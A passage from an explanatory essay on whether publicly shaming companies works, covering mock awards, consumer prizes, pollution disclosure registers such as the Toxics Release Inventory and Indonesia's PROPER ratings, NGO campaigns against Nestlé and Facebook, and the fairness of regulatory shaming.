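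An optician is probably easier to embarrass than Meta, because it depends on local customers who trust it and can buy their spectacles elsewhere. But the people harmed are passers-by, while the buyers seem content. Galaxus, a Swiss online shop that did not win a prize, sold four times as many smart glasses as in 2025 despite their poor reputation, according to *Galaxus verkauft viermal mehr Smart Glasses als 2025* (Lercher, 2026).

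If the opticians stop selling the glasses, it will be hard to tell whether the mock award was the reason. Schurter (2026) reported in *«Perversling-Brillen»* that the human rights organisation HateAid had already taken legal steps in August to stop sales in Germany. According to anubis, Hamburg's data protection authority had also confirmed that the small light meant to warn people they are being recorded was inadequate.

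### Prizes for bad products

The effects of consumer prizes are easier to trace, because these prizes often condemn one product, and anyone can later check whether the company still sells it. The German consumer group foodwatch has awarded the Goldener Windbeutel for misleading food advertising since 2009. The name means "golden cream puff", but *Windbeutel* can also mean "windbag". foodwatch draws up a shortlist and the public votes online.

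The results are mixed. Danone's yoghurt drink Actimel won in 2009 and Ferrero's snack Milchschnitte in 2011, and both stayed on sale. The 2012 winner was a range of sugary instant teas for small children made by the baby-food company Hipp, which then said it would withdraw them and sell unsweetened tea bags instead. This change was substantive, and we would expect it from the evidence on reputational loss, since a baby-food company depends on parents' trust. It was also inexpensive, because Hipp could replace a tea more easily than Ferrero could give up one of its best-known brands.

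The Consumerist, a US consumer blog, ran "Worst Company in America" as a knockout tournament decided by readers' votes. The video game publisher Electronic Arts won in 2012 and 2013, beating Bank of America in the final both times. Many Americans had recently lost their homes in a foreclosure crisis in which Bank of America was heavily involved, so the vote was a poor measure of harm, though it did show which company had the angriest and best-organised customers.

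EA treated the first win as a joke, saying that companies such as BP and Halliburton must be relieved not to have made the list. It took the vote more seriously the next year, when its chief operating officer, Peter Moore, published a blog post called "We Can Do Better" while people were still voting. He admitted mistakes, including the launch of *SimCity*, a game that needed a constant internet connection and failed when EA's servers could not cope. He rejected other complaints outright, including objections to gay characters in EA's games.

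EA changed several policies over the following year. In May 2013 it dropped Online Pass, which charged buyers of second-hand games extra to play online. In August it began offering refunds on its own downloaded games for a short time after purchase, and in March 2014 it let people play *SimCity* offline. These were substantive changes that addressed specific customer complaints.

However, EA could already see the problem in other ways. The same customers were complaining on forums, writing bad reviews and asking for refunds, and EA's chief executive had resigned in March 2013, before the second vote, after the company missed its financial targets. The prize did at least prompt a senior executive to respond in public, which neither the opticians nor Meta seems to have done.

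The improvement also did not last. In November 2017 players revolted against *Star Wars Battlefront II*, which sold randomly chosen advantages over other players. EA suspended the purchases just before the game's official release. The Consumerist had closed the month before, so the players got this result without an award.

### What the joke adds

The most obvious benefit of mock awards is attention, because a ceremony with a silly trophy gives newspapers a date and a headline. Journalists regularly call the Big Brother Awards the "Oscars for surveillance", and Scheibchen used a version of the phrase in her headline. In BigBrotherAwards' *Opening Adress* (2020), Gerhart Baum, a former German interior minister and long-standing supporter of the awards, credited them with bringing some issues, such as loyalty cards, to public attention for the first time.

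Experiments on advertising support the claim about attention. Martin Eisend's *A Meta-Analysis of Humor in Advertising* (2009) pooled earlier studies and found that funny advertisements attracted more attention and were better liked, but made the advertiser less credible. Advertisers can often accept some loss of credibility, but an organisation that accuses a company of breaking the law needs people to believe it.

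In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested funny messages about social issues, which are closer to a mock award. People who found a message funny paid close attention to it and argued with it less, which should have made it more persuasive. But they also dismissed it as only a joke, which the researchers call discounting, so it had little influence on their opinions at the time. The researchers found some signs that the messages became more persuasive later, perhaps because people remembered the point but forgot it came from a joke. If so, a survey on the night of a ceremony would underestimate its effect, but the evidence for the delay is thin.

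A third study, *Humorous Complaining* (2015) by Peter McGraw, Caleb Warren and Christina Kan, compared funny and serious consumer complaints. Funny complaints were better at entertaining people and warning them about a product, but worse at winning sympathy or getting the problem fixed, because a joke suggests that the situation isn't so bad. That is a serious drawback for an award meant to get somebody to act.

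Humour seems to help an audience learn a fact, but it may weaken their disapproval and their will to act. That tradeoff is worthwhile when hardly anybody knows the facts. It made less sense for H&M, whose files had been in the newspapers for almost a year. How much a mock award's humour weakens these reactions is uncertain, because the experiments mostly used advertisements or short messages, and readers of a mock award may already trust the jury.

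Organisers can reduce the drawbacks of humour by keeping jokes separate from the evidence. The H&M speech does this well, as it is almost entirely serious until the congratulations at the end. The Metro speech mixed real plans with invented scenes, so a reader could not easily tell how much of it was true. A real chip that anybody could detect with a chip reader had more effect than imagined chips had in two years. But a hidden chip in a customer's own wallet is also more alarming than a warning about the future, so tone explains only part of the difference.

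The experiments measured what audiences thought, not how the target felt. The Sears directors seem to have minded being laughed at by people they knew, and ridicule might embarrass an executive even if it doesn't change public opinion. But a company that wins a mock award can easily deflect the ridicule by laughing along, as EA did in 2012.

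## What have environmental shaming campaigns achieved?

Public exposure has led companies to pollute less, though probably not by as much as its supporters suggest. The best evidence comes from Indonesia, where the government gave factories colour-coded grades and the worst-rated ones cut the concentration of their water pollution by about a third. Other governments have published registers of what each factory releases, leaving newspapers and campaigners to condemn the polluters. Campaigns against single brands have won promises within months or a couple of years, but the companies then took many years to keep them or kept them in ways that left much of the pollution in place.

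### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to disclose their releases of toxic chemicals, but not to reduce them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures every year in the Toxics Release Inventory. At first the requirement applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical.

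The first emissions figures came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that the companies that reported emissions lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value that day. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Together, the two studies appear to show that publishing the figures led to press coverage, then worried investors, then cleaner factories.

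The doubtful link is the investors. Every company had its event on the same day, so a single piece of news, such as a change in the oil price, could move many of the shares together, and averaging would not cancel it out. The uncertainty in the average is then larger than it looks:

standard error = (σ ÷ √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

σ is the usual variation in one share's abnormal return, n is the number of companies, and ρ is the correlation between their returns. With 100 companies and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error is about 3.3 times as large as it would be if the companies were independent. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) corrected for this correlation among oil companies and found no significant fall in their share prices. The paper covers only one industry, but the objection applies to any study that treats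 the companies as independent.

Konar and Cohen's result is harder to dismiss, because random movements in share prices would not predict which companies clean up. But investors may have put a lower value on the companies they expected to face new rules or clean-up bills. Those companies would then have cut emissions to comply, even if the figures had not embarrassed them.

### How much did releases fall?

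Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994. By 2023 they were 54 percent lower than 25 years earlier, although the economy had grown by 75 percent, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. EPA (2025) presented these figures as evidence that American industry keeps improving.

Nobody had measured toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Bui instead studied petroleum refineries, which reported some of the largest reductions. The reductions were real, and did not come from switching to unlisted chemicals or making different products. However, toxic releases fell most where refineries spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the law had long limited. Much of the equipment that removes those pollutants also removes toxic ones. Bui concludes that people have given the register too much credit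 and conventional regulation too little.

The companies also supply the figures themselves. Bui reports that the first year's data were unreliable and that government quality checks covered only about 50 plants. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had reported.

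They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many kinds of natural data, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern called Benford's law:

share of numbers that begin with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 percent of numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent or guess numbers seldom reproduce this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit it. Figures in the register as a whole do fit, so companies are unlikely to have invented figures on a large scale.

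Mistakes can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters once found figures that pointed to dangerous emissions, with no public outcry or enforcement, but then discovered that the figures were wrong.

Even when the figures are accurate, a company can improve its ranking without reducing harm. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, points out that a company could leave the top of the list by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier. The register also measures emissions in pounds, although a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when EPA added chemicals to the register, large companies reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones.

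### Indonesia's colour ratings

In the early 1990s Indonesia's industry was growing by around 10 percent a year, and its new environmental agency, BAPEDAL, was too weak to enforce water standards. In June 1995 the agency launched the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating (PROPER), which cost only about $350 per company per year.

PROPER rated each factory by colour. Black meant virtually no effort to control pollution, and red meant some effort that fell short of the legal standard. Blue plants met the standard, green plants did much better than it required, and gold was for international excellence. No plant earned gold in the first three years. García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, explain that the agency wanted a rating simpler than raw data, which the public might misread, and fairer than a plain pass or fail.

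The agency privately told 187 plants their colours and warned them it would publish the ratings in December. The table covers the 168 plants it rated in all four rounds.

| Rating round | Black | Red | Blue | Green | Share meeting the legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1995 (private) | 6 | 103 | 55 | 4 | 35% |
| December 1995 | 3 | 95 | 67 | 3 | 42% |
| July 1997 | 3 | 77 | 81 | 7 | 52% |
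| June 1998 | 1 | 91 | 70 | 6 | 45% |

Five of the six black plants and 27 of the 103 red ones moved up before the agency published their ratings. As in Slovenia, the threat of being named was enough for some. But 17 of the 55 blue plants dropped to red or black in the same six months. Ratings evidently varied a good deal between rounds, so some of the worst plants would have improved even without the threat, through regression to the mean.

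Unlike the Slovenian debtors, poorly rated plants kept improving after publication. More than a quarter of the plants rated red or black in December 1995 had reached blue or green by September 1996, according to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*. One likely reason is that a factory often needs new equipment to clean its waste water, whereas a debtor with money in the bank can pay at once. The gains partly reversed in 1998, when the Asian financial crisis left companies with more urgent problems and the program collapsed.

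García López and colleagues compared 76 plants that the program rated with a control group of 56 that it didn't. The unrated plants had taken part in an earlier clean-up scheme, and BAPEDAL apparently left them out because it couldn't afford to rate every plant. The researchers used monthly readings from the two years before the launch and the two years after. The readings showed how much oxygen the waste in the water uses up as it decays, a common indicator of organic pollution.

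Among plants with poor records, the logarithm of the pollution concentration fell by 0.178 a month after a plant joined and by another 0.212 after six months. Together that gives:

change = e^(−0.178 − 0.212) − 1 ≈ −32%

A second measure of organic pollution fell by 33 percent. Plants with good records did not react immediately, and their later improvement did not appear in some versions of the analysis.

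This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Its weakness is that the researchers allowed for a steady trend in each industry but not for sudden changes that affected all plants at once. If something else had made every factory cleaner in mid-1995, the estimated effect of PROPER would have included part of that improvement. A later study by the same team, García, Afsah and Sterner's *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*, acknowledges that critics had raised such outside causes.

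Companies could also lower the concentration of a pollutant by diluting their waste with water. Among 44 failing plants with enough data, water use rose by no more than about 10 percent, and the total pollution they discharged still fell. Some plants measured their own waste and reported lower figures than the agency's inspectors did, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

It is less clear that embarrassment caused the cuts. Nabiel Makarim, the official who conceived PROPER, expected bad publicity to work better than praise because Indonesians strongly dislike losing face. The pattern fits his view, but also the simpler explanation that the first cuts are the cheapest. Managers said the agency's one-page checklist had shown them problems at their plants. Some probably also took the ratings as a sign that the agency was finally serious about enforcement. *Which Firms are More Sensitive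 to Public Disclosure Schemes for Pollution Control* (2009) found that foreign-owned plants responded more than private Indonesian ones, and that badly rated plants responded more if they were in densely populated areas. Foreign owners may have had customers and reputations abroad to protect, and plants in crowded areas had more neighbours to complain.

Indonesia revived PROPER in 2002 and extended it to farming, mining, and oil and gas. The Philippines and China copied the idea.

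### Ratings for investors

Private firms also publish ratings. KLD Research and Analytics rated American companies on their environmental and social records so that investors could favour the responsible ones. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Most of the extra reduction came from companies that could improve at low cost and from companies in heavily regulated industries.

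High toxic emissions could contribute to a poor KLD rating, so regression to the mean may explain part of the improvement. But it does not easily explain why regulated industries responded more. A company that depends on permits and inspectors has more to gain from a better record. That would make the rating most useful where someone else already had power over the company.

Ratings may also influence companies indirectly. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) used the same ratings to test whether companies pollute less when more of their competitors are rated. Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) reports that they found this effect. If so, comparing rated with unrated companies understates what the ratings achieve, because some unrated companies have cut their pollution too.

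### Nestlé's palm oil

On 17 March 2010 Greenpeace released a video in which an office worker opens a Kit Kat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Greenpeace wanted Nestlé, which makes Kit Kats in most countries, to stop buying palm oil from Sinar Mas, an Indonesian conglomerate that was clearing rainforest and peatland. Nestlé got YouTube to remove the video for breach of copyright, which drew more attention to it, and whoever ran Nestlé's Facebook page argued rudely with critics.

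Nestlé ended its direct contracts with Sinar Mas on the day the campaign began, but still got the group's oil through traders. In May it promised to exclude suppliers linked to deforestation and brought in a non-profit, The Forest Trust, to check its suppliers. It also committed to ending deforestation in its supply chain by 2020.

Nestlé missed that deadline. It reported, based partly on satellite monitoring, that about 90 percent of its supplies of the main commodities linked to forest loss were deforestation-free at the end of 2020. In *Final Countdown* (2018), Greenpeace, an interested party, had linked Nestlé and other big brands to palm oil groups that were still clearing forest. The change was still substantive. In 2010 Nestlé couldn't say where much of its palm oil came from, and a decade later it was tracing most of it.

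The campaign may have had its largest effect on the supplier, Sinar Mas. Unilever had already suspended purchases from the group, and Burger King followed in September 2010. Few shoppers had heard of the group's palm oil company, Golden Agri-Resources, but it sold to companies they knew. In February 2011, Golden Agri-Resources adopted a policy against clearing valuable forest.

The effect on Indonesia's forests is harder to establish. In *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion and lower oil prices* (2022), David Gaveau and colleagues used satellite images to show that companies were clearing much less forest for plantations by 2019. Palm oil had also become cheaper, which made new plantations less attractive. Corporate promises may have contributed to the decline, but they cannot be credited with all of it.

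### Coal power for data centres

In 2010 Facebook announced that it would build its first data centre in Oregon, where the local utility relied heavily on coal. Greenpeace started a campaign called "Unfriend Coal", run largely on Facebook, and demanded that the company commit to phasing out coal power. In a joint statement with Greenpeace in December 2011, Facebook set a goal of running on clean and renewable energy, with no deadline, and said it would prefer sites where such power was available.

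Apple gave in faster. In April 2012 Greenpeace criticised Apple for running its data centres on coal and nuclear power. The next month Apple promised that its site in Maiden, North Carolina, would run entirely on renewable energy by the end of the year.

By their own accounting, both companies kept their word. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, said it had matched all its electricity use with renewable energy in 2020. This means that over the year it bought enough renewable power, or certificates for it, to equal the electricity it used. A company can do this while its data centres draw electricity from gas or coal plants every night. Isabel O'Brien (2024) reported in the *Guardian* that Meta's official figure for carbon dioxide emissions from its data centres' electricity in 2022 was 273 tonnes. The figure was more than 3.8 million tonnes when calculated from the power plants on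 the local grids.

The official figure is true, and Meta's purchases did help pay for new wind and solar farms. But Greenpeace's campaign was about coal, and demand for electricity has since grown enormously. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that a utility in Omaha, Nebraska, had postponed its plan to stop burning coal at one plant, largely because of demand from data centres, including Meta's and Google's. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators approved three gas-fired power plants to supply a new Meta data centre. Meta's promise about annual purchases did not restrain it much once it needed far more power quickly.

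The campaigns also coincided with a steep fall in the price of wind and solar power. Google, which Greenpeace treated more favorably, signed its first large wind power contract in 2010. Facebook would probably have bought a lot of renewable energy eventually, so the campaign may mainly have led it to do so sooner.

### Which companies do campaigners target, and how often do they win?

Famous victories are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. The psychologist Monroe Friedman studied 90 American consumer boycotts from the 1970s and found that about 27 percent achieved their aims at least in part, though most of these boycotts were not about the environment. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), on boycotts between 1990 and 2005, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention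 and when their reputation was already declining. Boycotts may therefore work mainly by attracting news coverage, even if few customers take part.

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm Responses to Secondary Stakeholder Action*, studied more than 600 actions by campaigners against companies in the United States. They concluded that a company's response depended partly on how powerful the group was compared with the company, and on whether the group's request seemed legitimate. Greenpeace is large, and it asked Nestlé to drop one supplier, a much smaller demand than to stop using palm oil.

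Campaigners also choose companies that are easy to embarrass. *Shaming the Corporation* (Bartley and Child, 2014) found that the anti-sweatshop campaign of the 1990s mostly targeted large companies with well-known brands, rather than simply the worst employers. Greenpeace did the same when it attacked Nestlé over what a plantation company had done. The success rate of such campaigns is therefore weak evidence of how shaming would affect obscure companies, which campaigners rarely name.

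Repeated pressure may have a slower effect. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Those that activists often targeted tended to adopt defensive measures such as social responsibility reports and board committees. These may have been cosmetic at first, but companies that had them became more likely to concede to later challenges, perhaps because people inside the company were now responsible for social issues. Some companies instead respond to criticism by saying less about the environment, which leaves campaigners with fewer promises to hold them to.

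All of these studies count a concession when a company agrees to something, but it can take ten years to find out how much the agreement achieved, as it did with Nestlé and Facebook.

### Methane leaks seen from space

Satellites can now detect large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from individual oil and gas sites, coal mines and landfills. This addresses the main weakness of the Toxics Release Inventory, which is that it relies on polluters' own figures. Carbon Mapper, an American non-profit, publishes images and coordinates of the plumes it finds, so anyone who knows who owns the site can identify the company.

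The UN Environment Programme's alert system tells governments and companies about large methane leaks privately and publishes the data later. According to its *An Eye on Methane* (2025), the share of alerts that drew a response rose from 1 percent to 12 percent in a year. Most still went unanswered, much as companies ignored private reports about spam in the American trial. A response also does not mean that the leak was repaired. Stopping a leak is often cheap, and a company can sometimes sell the gas it saves, so naming ought to work well for methane. Nobody seems to have tested this yet by comparing named emitters with similar unnamed ones.

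### Why would companies clean up if investors don't care?

American polluters' shares fall by roughly the amount the companies will pay in penalties, with no sign of further reputational loss. Cohen noted in 2001 that this is hard to reconcile with the Toxics Release Inventory, where companies polluted less after their shares fell. Part of the explanation is probably that investors were forecasting legal and clean-up costs, but companies also had reasons to pollute less that were unrelated to their share price.

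Doshi and colleagues found the clearest sign of this. When EPA extended the register, plants belonging to privately owned companies improved faster than others, even though those companies have no publicly traded shares that could lose value. Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster. Executives there live near the pollution and among people who may have read about it, much as the directors of Sears met people who had seen the advertisement about them.

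**Local communities** can oppose a permit or a planning application. Cohen cites research finding that reported releases fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and that communities have more influence where residents are richer and better educated. If that is right, a register protects people least in the poor neighbourhoods where many factories stand. It's unclear whether neighbours use the figures at all. Bui and a colleague found no effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts, but Nicholas Sanders found that new data changed households' beliefs about local pollution. Newspapers may make the difference. Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and released less, perhaps to avoid coverage.

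Regulators can base rules on published figures. Bui thinks this is the most likely way the register affected refineries, because refineries in states with their own targets for toxic releases were cleaner than the rest. In 2023 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit, used EPA data to map plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. It found that more than 14 million people lived within five miles of a facility that emitted the gas. Campaigners used the maps to press the government for tighter limits.

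Pressure from business buyers and consumer brands was decisive in the case of Sinar Mas. Most factories in the Toxics Release Inventory make chemicals, metals or paper for other companies, so this pressure reaches them only if a well-known customer takes up the issue.

**Competitors** matter too. Many corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched the register to see how they ranked. The best evidence that competitors matter comes from a separate federal program that has required large American facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the program published the data, while measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no effect. The author's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) adds that differences in emissions between facilities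 in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent, as we would expect if laggards were copying their rivals. Companies also worried about future laws, so a manager whose plant ranked near the bottom may have feared regulation more than shame.

All of these routes depend on somebody publishing usable figures. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most facilities. Campaigners were still using the data in July 2026, when EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) set out how much different emitters were responsible for. Mulkey's *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (2026) reported that the agency has also stopped publishing estimates of cancer risk with its national air pollution data, after more than two decades. It still releases the raw pollution figures, but the people who lived near the sterilisation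 plants had wanted to know how much the gas raised their risk of cancer, which is hard to work out from tonnes emitted.

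## When does shaming fail, backfire or treat a company unfairly?

Shaming usually fails when the people whose opinions matter to the company don't disapprove of what it did. It can also backfire by making the company secretive or defiant, or by discrediting its critics. It is most likely to be unfair when the accusation is unproven, or when the company is too small to survive the publicity.

### Companies with little to lose

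Some corporations are "unshamable", according to van Erp. Tobacco, weapons and gambling companies already have poor reputations with the public, and the people who do business with them don't mind as long as they make money. Condemnation can even help a company. Van Erp cites research on Wall Street investment banks whose misconduct attracted clients, because the clients took it as a sign of boldness. Similarly, publishing executives' pay to embarrass them may only show other executives who has the highest status.

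Shaming can fail across a whole country. Greece publishes the names of tax evaders every year but has not seen the improvement Slovenia did. Scholars blame low tax morale, meaning many Greeks do not feel a strong duty to pay. This is only a guess, and many Greek debtors may have had no money after the country's debt crisis.

Shaming can fail when people who would disapprove are not paying attention. The economist Daniel Berkowitz studied penalty announcements by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which punishes companies for illegal dealings with countries under American sanctions. The announcements damaged companies' reputations enough to deter others in the industry only when the penalty was large and many people were searching for the agency online. The agency might therefore do better to announce penalties when its work is in the news. However, people probably search for it most just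 after new sanctions are introduced, when companies may already be more careful.

If a company is indifferent to shaming, the best response is to find an audience it does care about. FIFA could ignore football fans more easily than its sponsors Visa and Coca-Cola. Even a company that cares about its reputation may try less hard to improve if a much worse company tops the list, although that effect was small in the spam rankings.

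### Green hushing

The Dow Jones Sustainability Index, launched in 1999, recognises the top 10 percent of companies in each industry for sustainability. *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) found that members became less likely to mention their membership after a boycott, a protest or some other threat to their reputation, an effect the paper calls "green hush". For example, the chip maker Advanced Micro Devices joined the index in 2002 and promoted its membership for several years. In early 2006 an environmental group sued over the company's plan for a campus in a sensitive watershed near Austin, Texas, and the company then didn't mention the index for two years, according to the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability.

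The researchers' explanation is that companies fear being called hypocrites, because a company that boasts about its record invites critics to look for exceptions. They worry that this slows the spread of good practices. Campaigners tend to target famous companies, which are the ones others copy. Lewis suggests that campaigners might achieve more by working with industry leaders than by stirring up outrage against them.

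That advice goes further than the evidence. The study measured what companies said, not how they treated the environment. Advanced Micro Devices stayed in the index until at least 2014, so its scores were still among the best in its industry while it kept quiet. Some of the silence may be an improvement, if companies with mixed records stopped boasting about them. Companies under attack also do not always say less. McDonnell, King and Soule found that companies activists often targeted were more likely to publish social responsibility reports. Companies may feel safer publishing a routine report than advertising an award.

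Green hushing does the most damage where companies' own statements are the only source of information. American factories have to report their toxic releases, so they cannot hide them by keeping quiet.

Carlos and Lewis later found that praise can also backfire, since a good rating for social responsibility can discourage the behaviour it rewards. In Allen's *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing*, Carlos still argues for patience because ratings may start a public debate that changes companies over decades. That may be true, but it would be very hard to test.

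### Companies that manage the announcement

A company that cannot prevent bad publicity can still try to soften it. Jordanoska's *The Political Economy of Reputational Sanctions for Controlling Corporate Crime* examines how British financial firms responded when their regulator began to publicise more of its enforcement work. The firms lobbied against new publicity powers, and their lawyers tried to limit the damage from individual cases. They could bargain because most cases end in a settlement. A firm that settles early with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pays 30 percent less and agrees the text of the public notice with the regulator. Its lawyers can argue about how the notice describes the offence, and its press office can prepare an apology for the day the notice appears.

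Notices can also lose force without any bargaining. *Naming without shaming* (Van Erp, 2011) examined the Dutch financial regulator, which published the names of companies it had punished but wrote the notices as technical guidance on the rules. In the capital market, where companies raise money from investors, this made the offences look less serious and the regulator look powerless. *Messy Business* (Van Erp, 2013) found that journalists often described financial misconduct as a grey area, and covered penalties against retail banks as a power struggle between the banks and the regulator. Readers who see a penalty as a dispute over technicalities have little reason to disapprove of the bank.

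Van Erp proposes that the notice explain why the conduct was wrong. Campaigners can also publish their own account, as the Big Brother jury did when it described H&M's clean-up less favourably than the data protection commissioner had. Neither stops a company from managing the news, but the public would at least hear another version.

### Companies that become defiant

Dutch financial intermediaries, the firms that sell other companies' financial products to the public, reacted differently from the capital market. The published penalties deterred them in general, but they also felt that the regulator was branding them as bad people, and they responded with defiance rather than compliance. They felt this even though the regulator had tried not to condemn anyone. A notice that gives only a name and an offence may seem more hostile than the regulator intended.

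Braithwaite's distinction between stigmatising and reintegrative shaming predicts this kind of defiance. He and Toni Makkai tested the theory on Australian nursing homes in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994). They used interviews about inspectors' attitudes to sort the inspection teams into three types. Some teams disapproved of violations but treated managers as capable of doing better. Others stigmatised managers who broke the rules, and the rest were tolerant and understanding. Makkai and Braithwaite then checked how well each home complied with the standards at its next inspection.

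Homes improved significantly when inspectors made it clear that the violations were wrong and that they expected the managers to put them right. Homes with stigmatising inspectors got worse by about as much, and homes with tolerant inspectors fell in between. So inspectors don't have to stop disapproving to overcome defiance.

The study is limited as evidence about public shaming. The benefit did not appear where inspectors and managers had no ties to each other, and a company on a public list usually has no relationship with the people who put it there. The inspectors also spoke to managers in person, whereas a published list reaches strangers. *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Harris, 2007) surveyed 652 Australian tax offenders and found that those who felt stigmatised were more likely to report evading tax again. Their names had not been published either, and people who intend to keep evading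 tax may be quicker to feel that officials treated them badly.

A publisher that lists companies can state what a company has to do to get off the list, and can announce the removal as prominently as the listing. Indonesia's factory ratings worked roughly like this.

### Mozilla, the "internet villain"

In July 2019 the Internet Services Providers' Association, the trade body for British internet providers, nominated Mozilla for "internet villain" at its annual awards. The nomination concerned DNS over HTTPS, a feature of Mozilla's Firefox browser.

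Before opening a website, a browser looks up the site's numerical address, usually by sending an unencrypted request to a server run by the user's internet provider. The provider can see which sites people visit and can refuse to look up the address of a blocked site. British providers used this to block images of child abuse and to run parental controls. DNS over HTTPS encrypts the request and can send it to another company's server, which bypasses the provider's filter.

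The association accused Mozilla of undermining British safety standards. Many security experts saw the feature as overdue protection for users' privacy and mocked the association for the nomination. A small provider, Andrews & Arnold, donated £2,940 to Mozilla, the amount it said membership of the association would have cost. Within days the association withdrew the nomination and scrapped the villain category for that year.

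The association was reasonably concerned about child protection, but its members also had a commercial interest in keeping the requests on their own servers. The people who paid most attention to its awards were technical specialists, many of whom thought Mozilla was right. A shamer can avoid this mistake by showing a nomination to knowledgeable outsiders before announcing it. If the association had done so, it would probably have heard the objections in private.

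Mozilla made the feature the default in the United States in 2020 but not in Britain. This is weak evidence that the nomination worked, because Mozilla had said when it was nominated that it had no plans to make the feature the default in Britain. Ministers and child-safety groups, who had more influence than a joke prize, had also raised concerns.

### Should regulators shame companies?

A government agency has more power and credibility than an internet association and can do more harm, so it needs a better justification for shaming a company. The law professor Sharon Yadin offers the fullest defence of shaming by agencies in *Regulatory Shaming* (2019). She defines regulatory shaming as an agency deliberately publishing negative information about a company, with a moral judgement attached, to serve a public purpose. An agency is shaming a company when it announces that the company has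 little regard for its customers' health, whereas requiring food companies to print the grams of trans fat on a label is ordinary disclosure.

Yadin's first argument is that shaming is cheap and gives regulators an extra option short of fines and prosecutions. The second is that shaming is democratic, because the agency only starts the process and the public decides whether the conduct was wrong and what to do about it. The third is that the usual objection to shaming people, that it is cruel and injures their dignity, doesn't carry over to companies. A company is an artificial legal person that cannot feel embarrassed, so it mainly stands to lose money. Yadin adds that anyone who chooses to do business through a company should expect damage to its reputation as one of the drawbacks.

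The third argument fits poorly with the evidence that shaming can work by embarrassing executives and directors, as it seems to have done at Sears. If shaming works this way, the objection about dignity applies to those people. The objection applies most when the victims are third parties, because investors then add little to the penalty and managers' embarrassment may be most of the pressure on the company.

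Yadin accepts part of this, agreeing that shaming can hurt employees, officers and shareholders, especially where the public identifies a company with its owner or chief executive. She advises regulators to choose the least harmful tool that will work. A defender of shaming could add that an executive who approved dangerous conduct deserves some embarrassment. That seems right, but it does not help an engineer who argued against the decision and now has the company's name on their CV.

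The democratic argument also has a weakness, because the public does not have to fit the punishment to the offence as a judge does. People may ignore a serious violation and boycott a company over a minor one. Yadin acknowledges that the agency has little control over the penalty once it has published the information.

### Harm out of proportion to the fault

Small companies are the most vulnerable to shaming. Among US employers with severe workplace safety violations, about 75 percent had 100 or fewer employees and roughly 55 percent had 25 or fewer, according to figures Yadin cites. A large company can hire lawyers and media advisers and wait for the story to pass, but a small one may go bankrupt, and then the workers the regulator meant to protect lose their jobs. A small company that survives, van Erp points out, may no longer be able to afford the safer equipment or extra staff that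 compliance requires.

If a published accusation is wrong, a retraction also seldom restores the company's reputation. Van Erp thinks this risk has grown because agencies now publish whole databases without checking every entry as carefully as a prosecutor would check a charge. The simplest safeguard is to show companies the information first and give them time to correct it. Indonesia's regulator gave factories six months' notice of their ratings. When the danger is immediate, however, a regulator may have to warn the public before the company has replied.

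Another complaint is that shaming punishes a company twice, since publicity often follows a fine for the same offence. Some legal scholars therefore want courts and regulators to reduce the fine to allow for the reputational damage. Even cancelling the fine would offset only about a ninth of the average reputational loss in Britain, which Armour and colleagues put at nearly nine times the fine. The complaint has little force where the victims were third parties, because there was no measurable reputational loss to offset.

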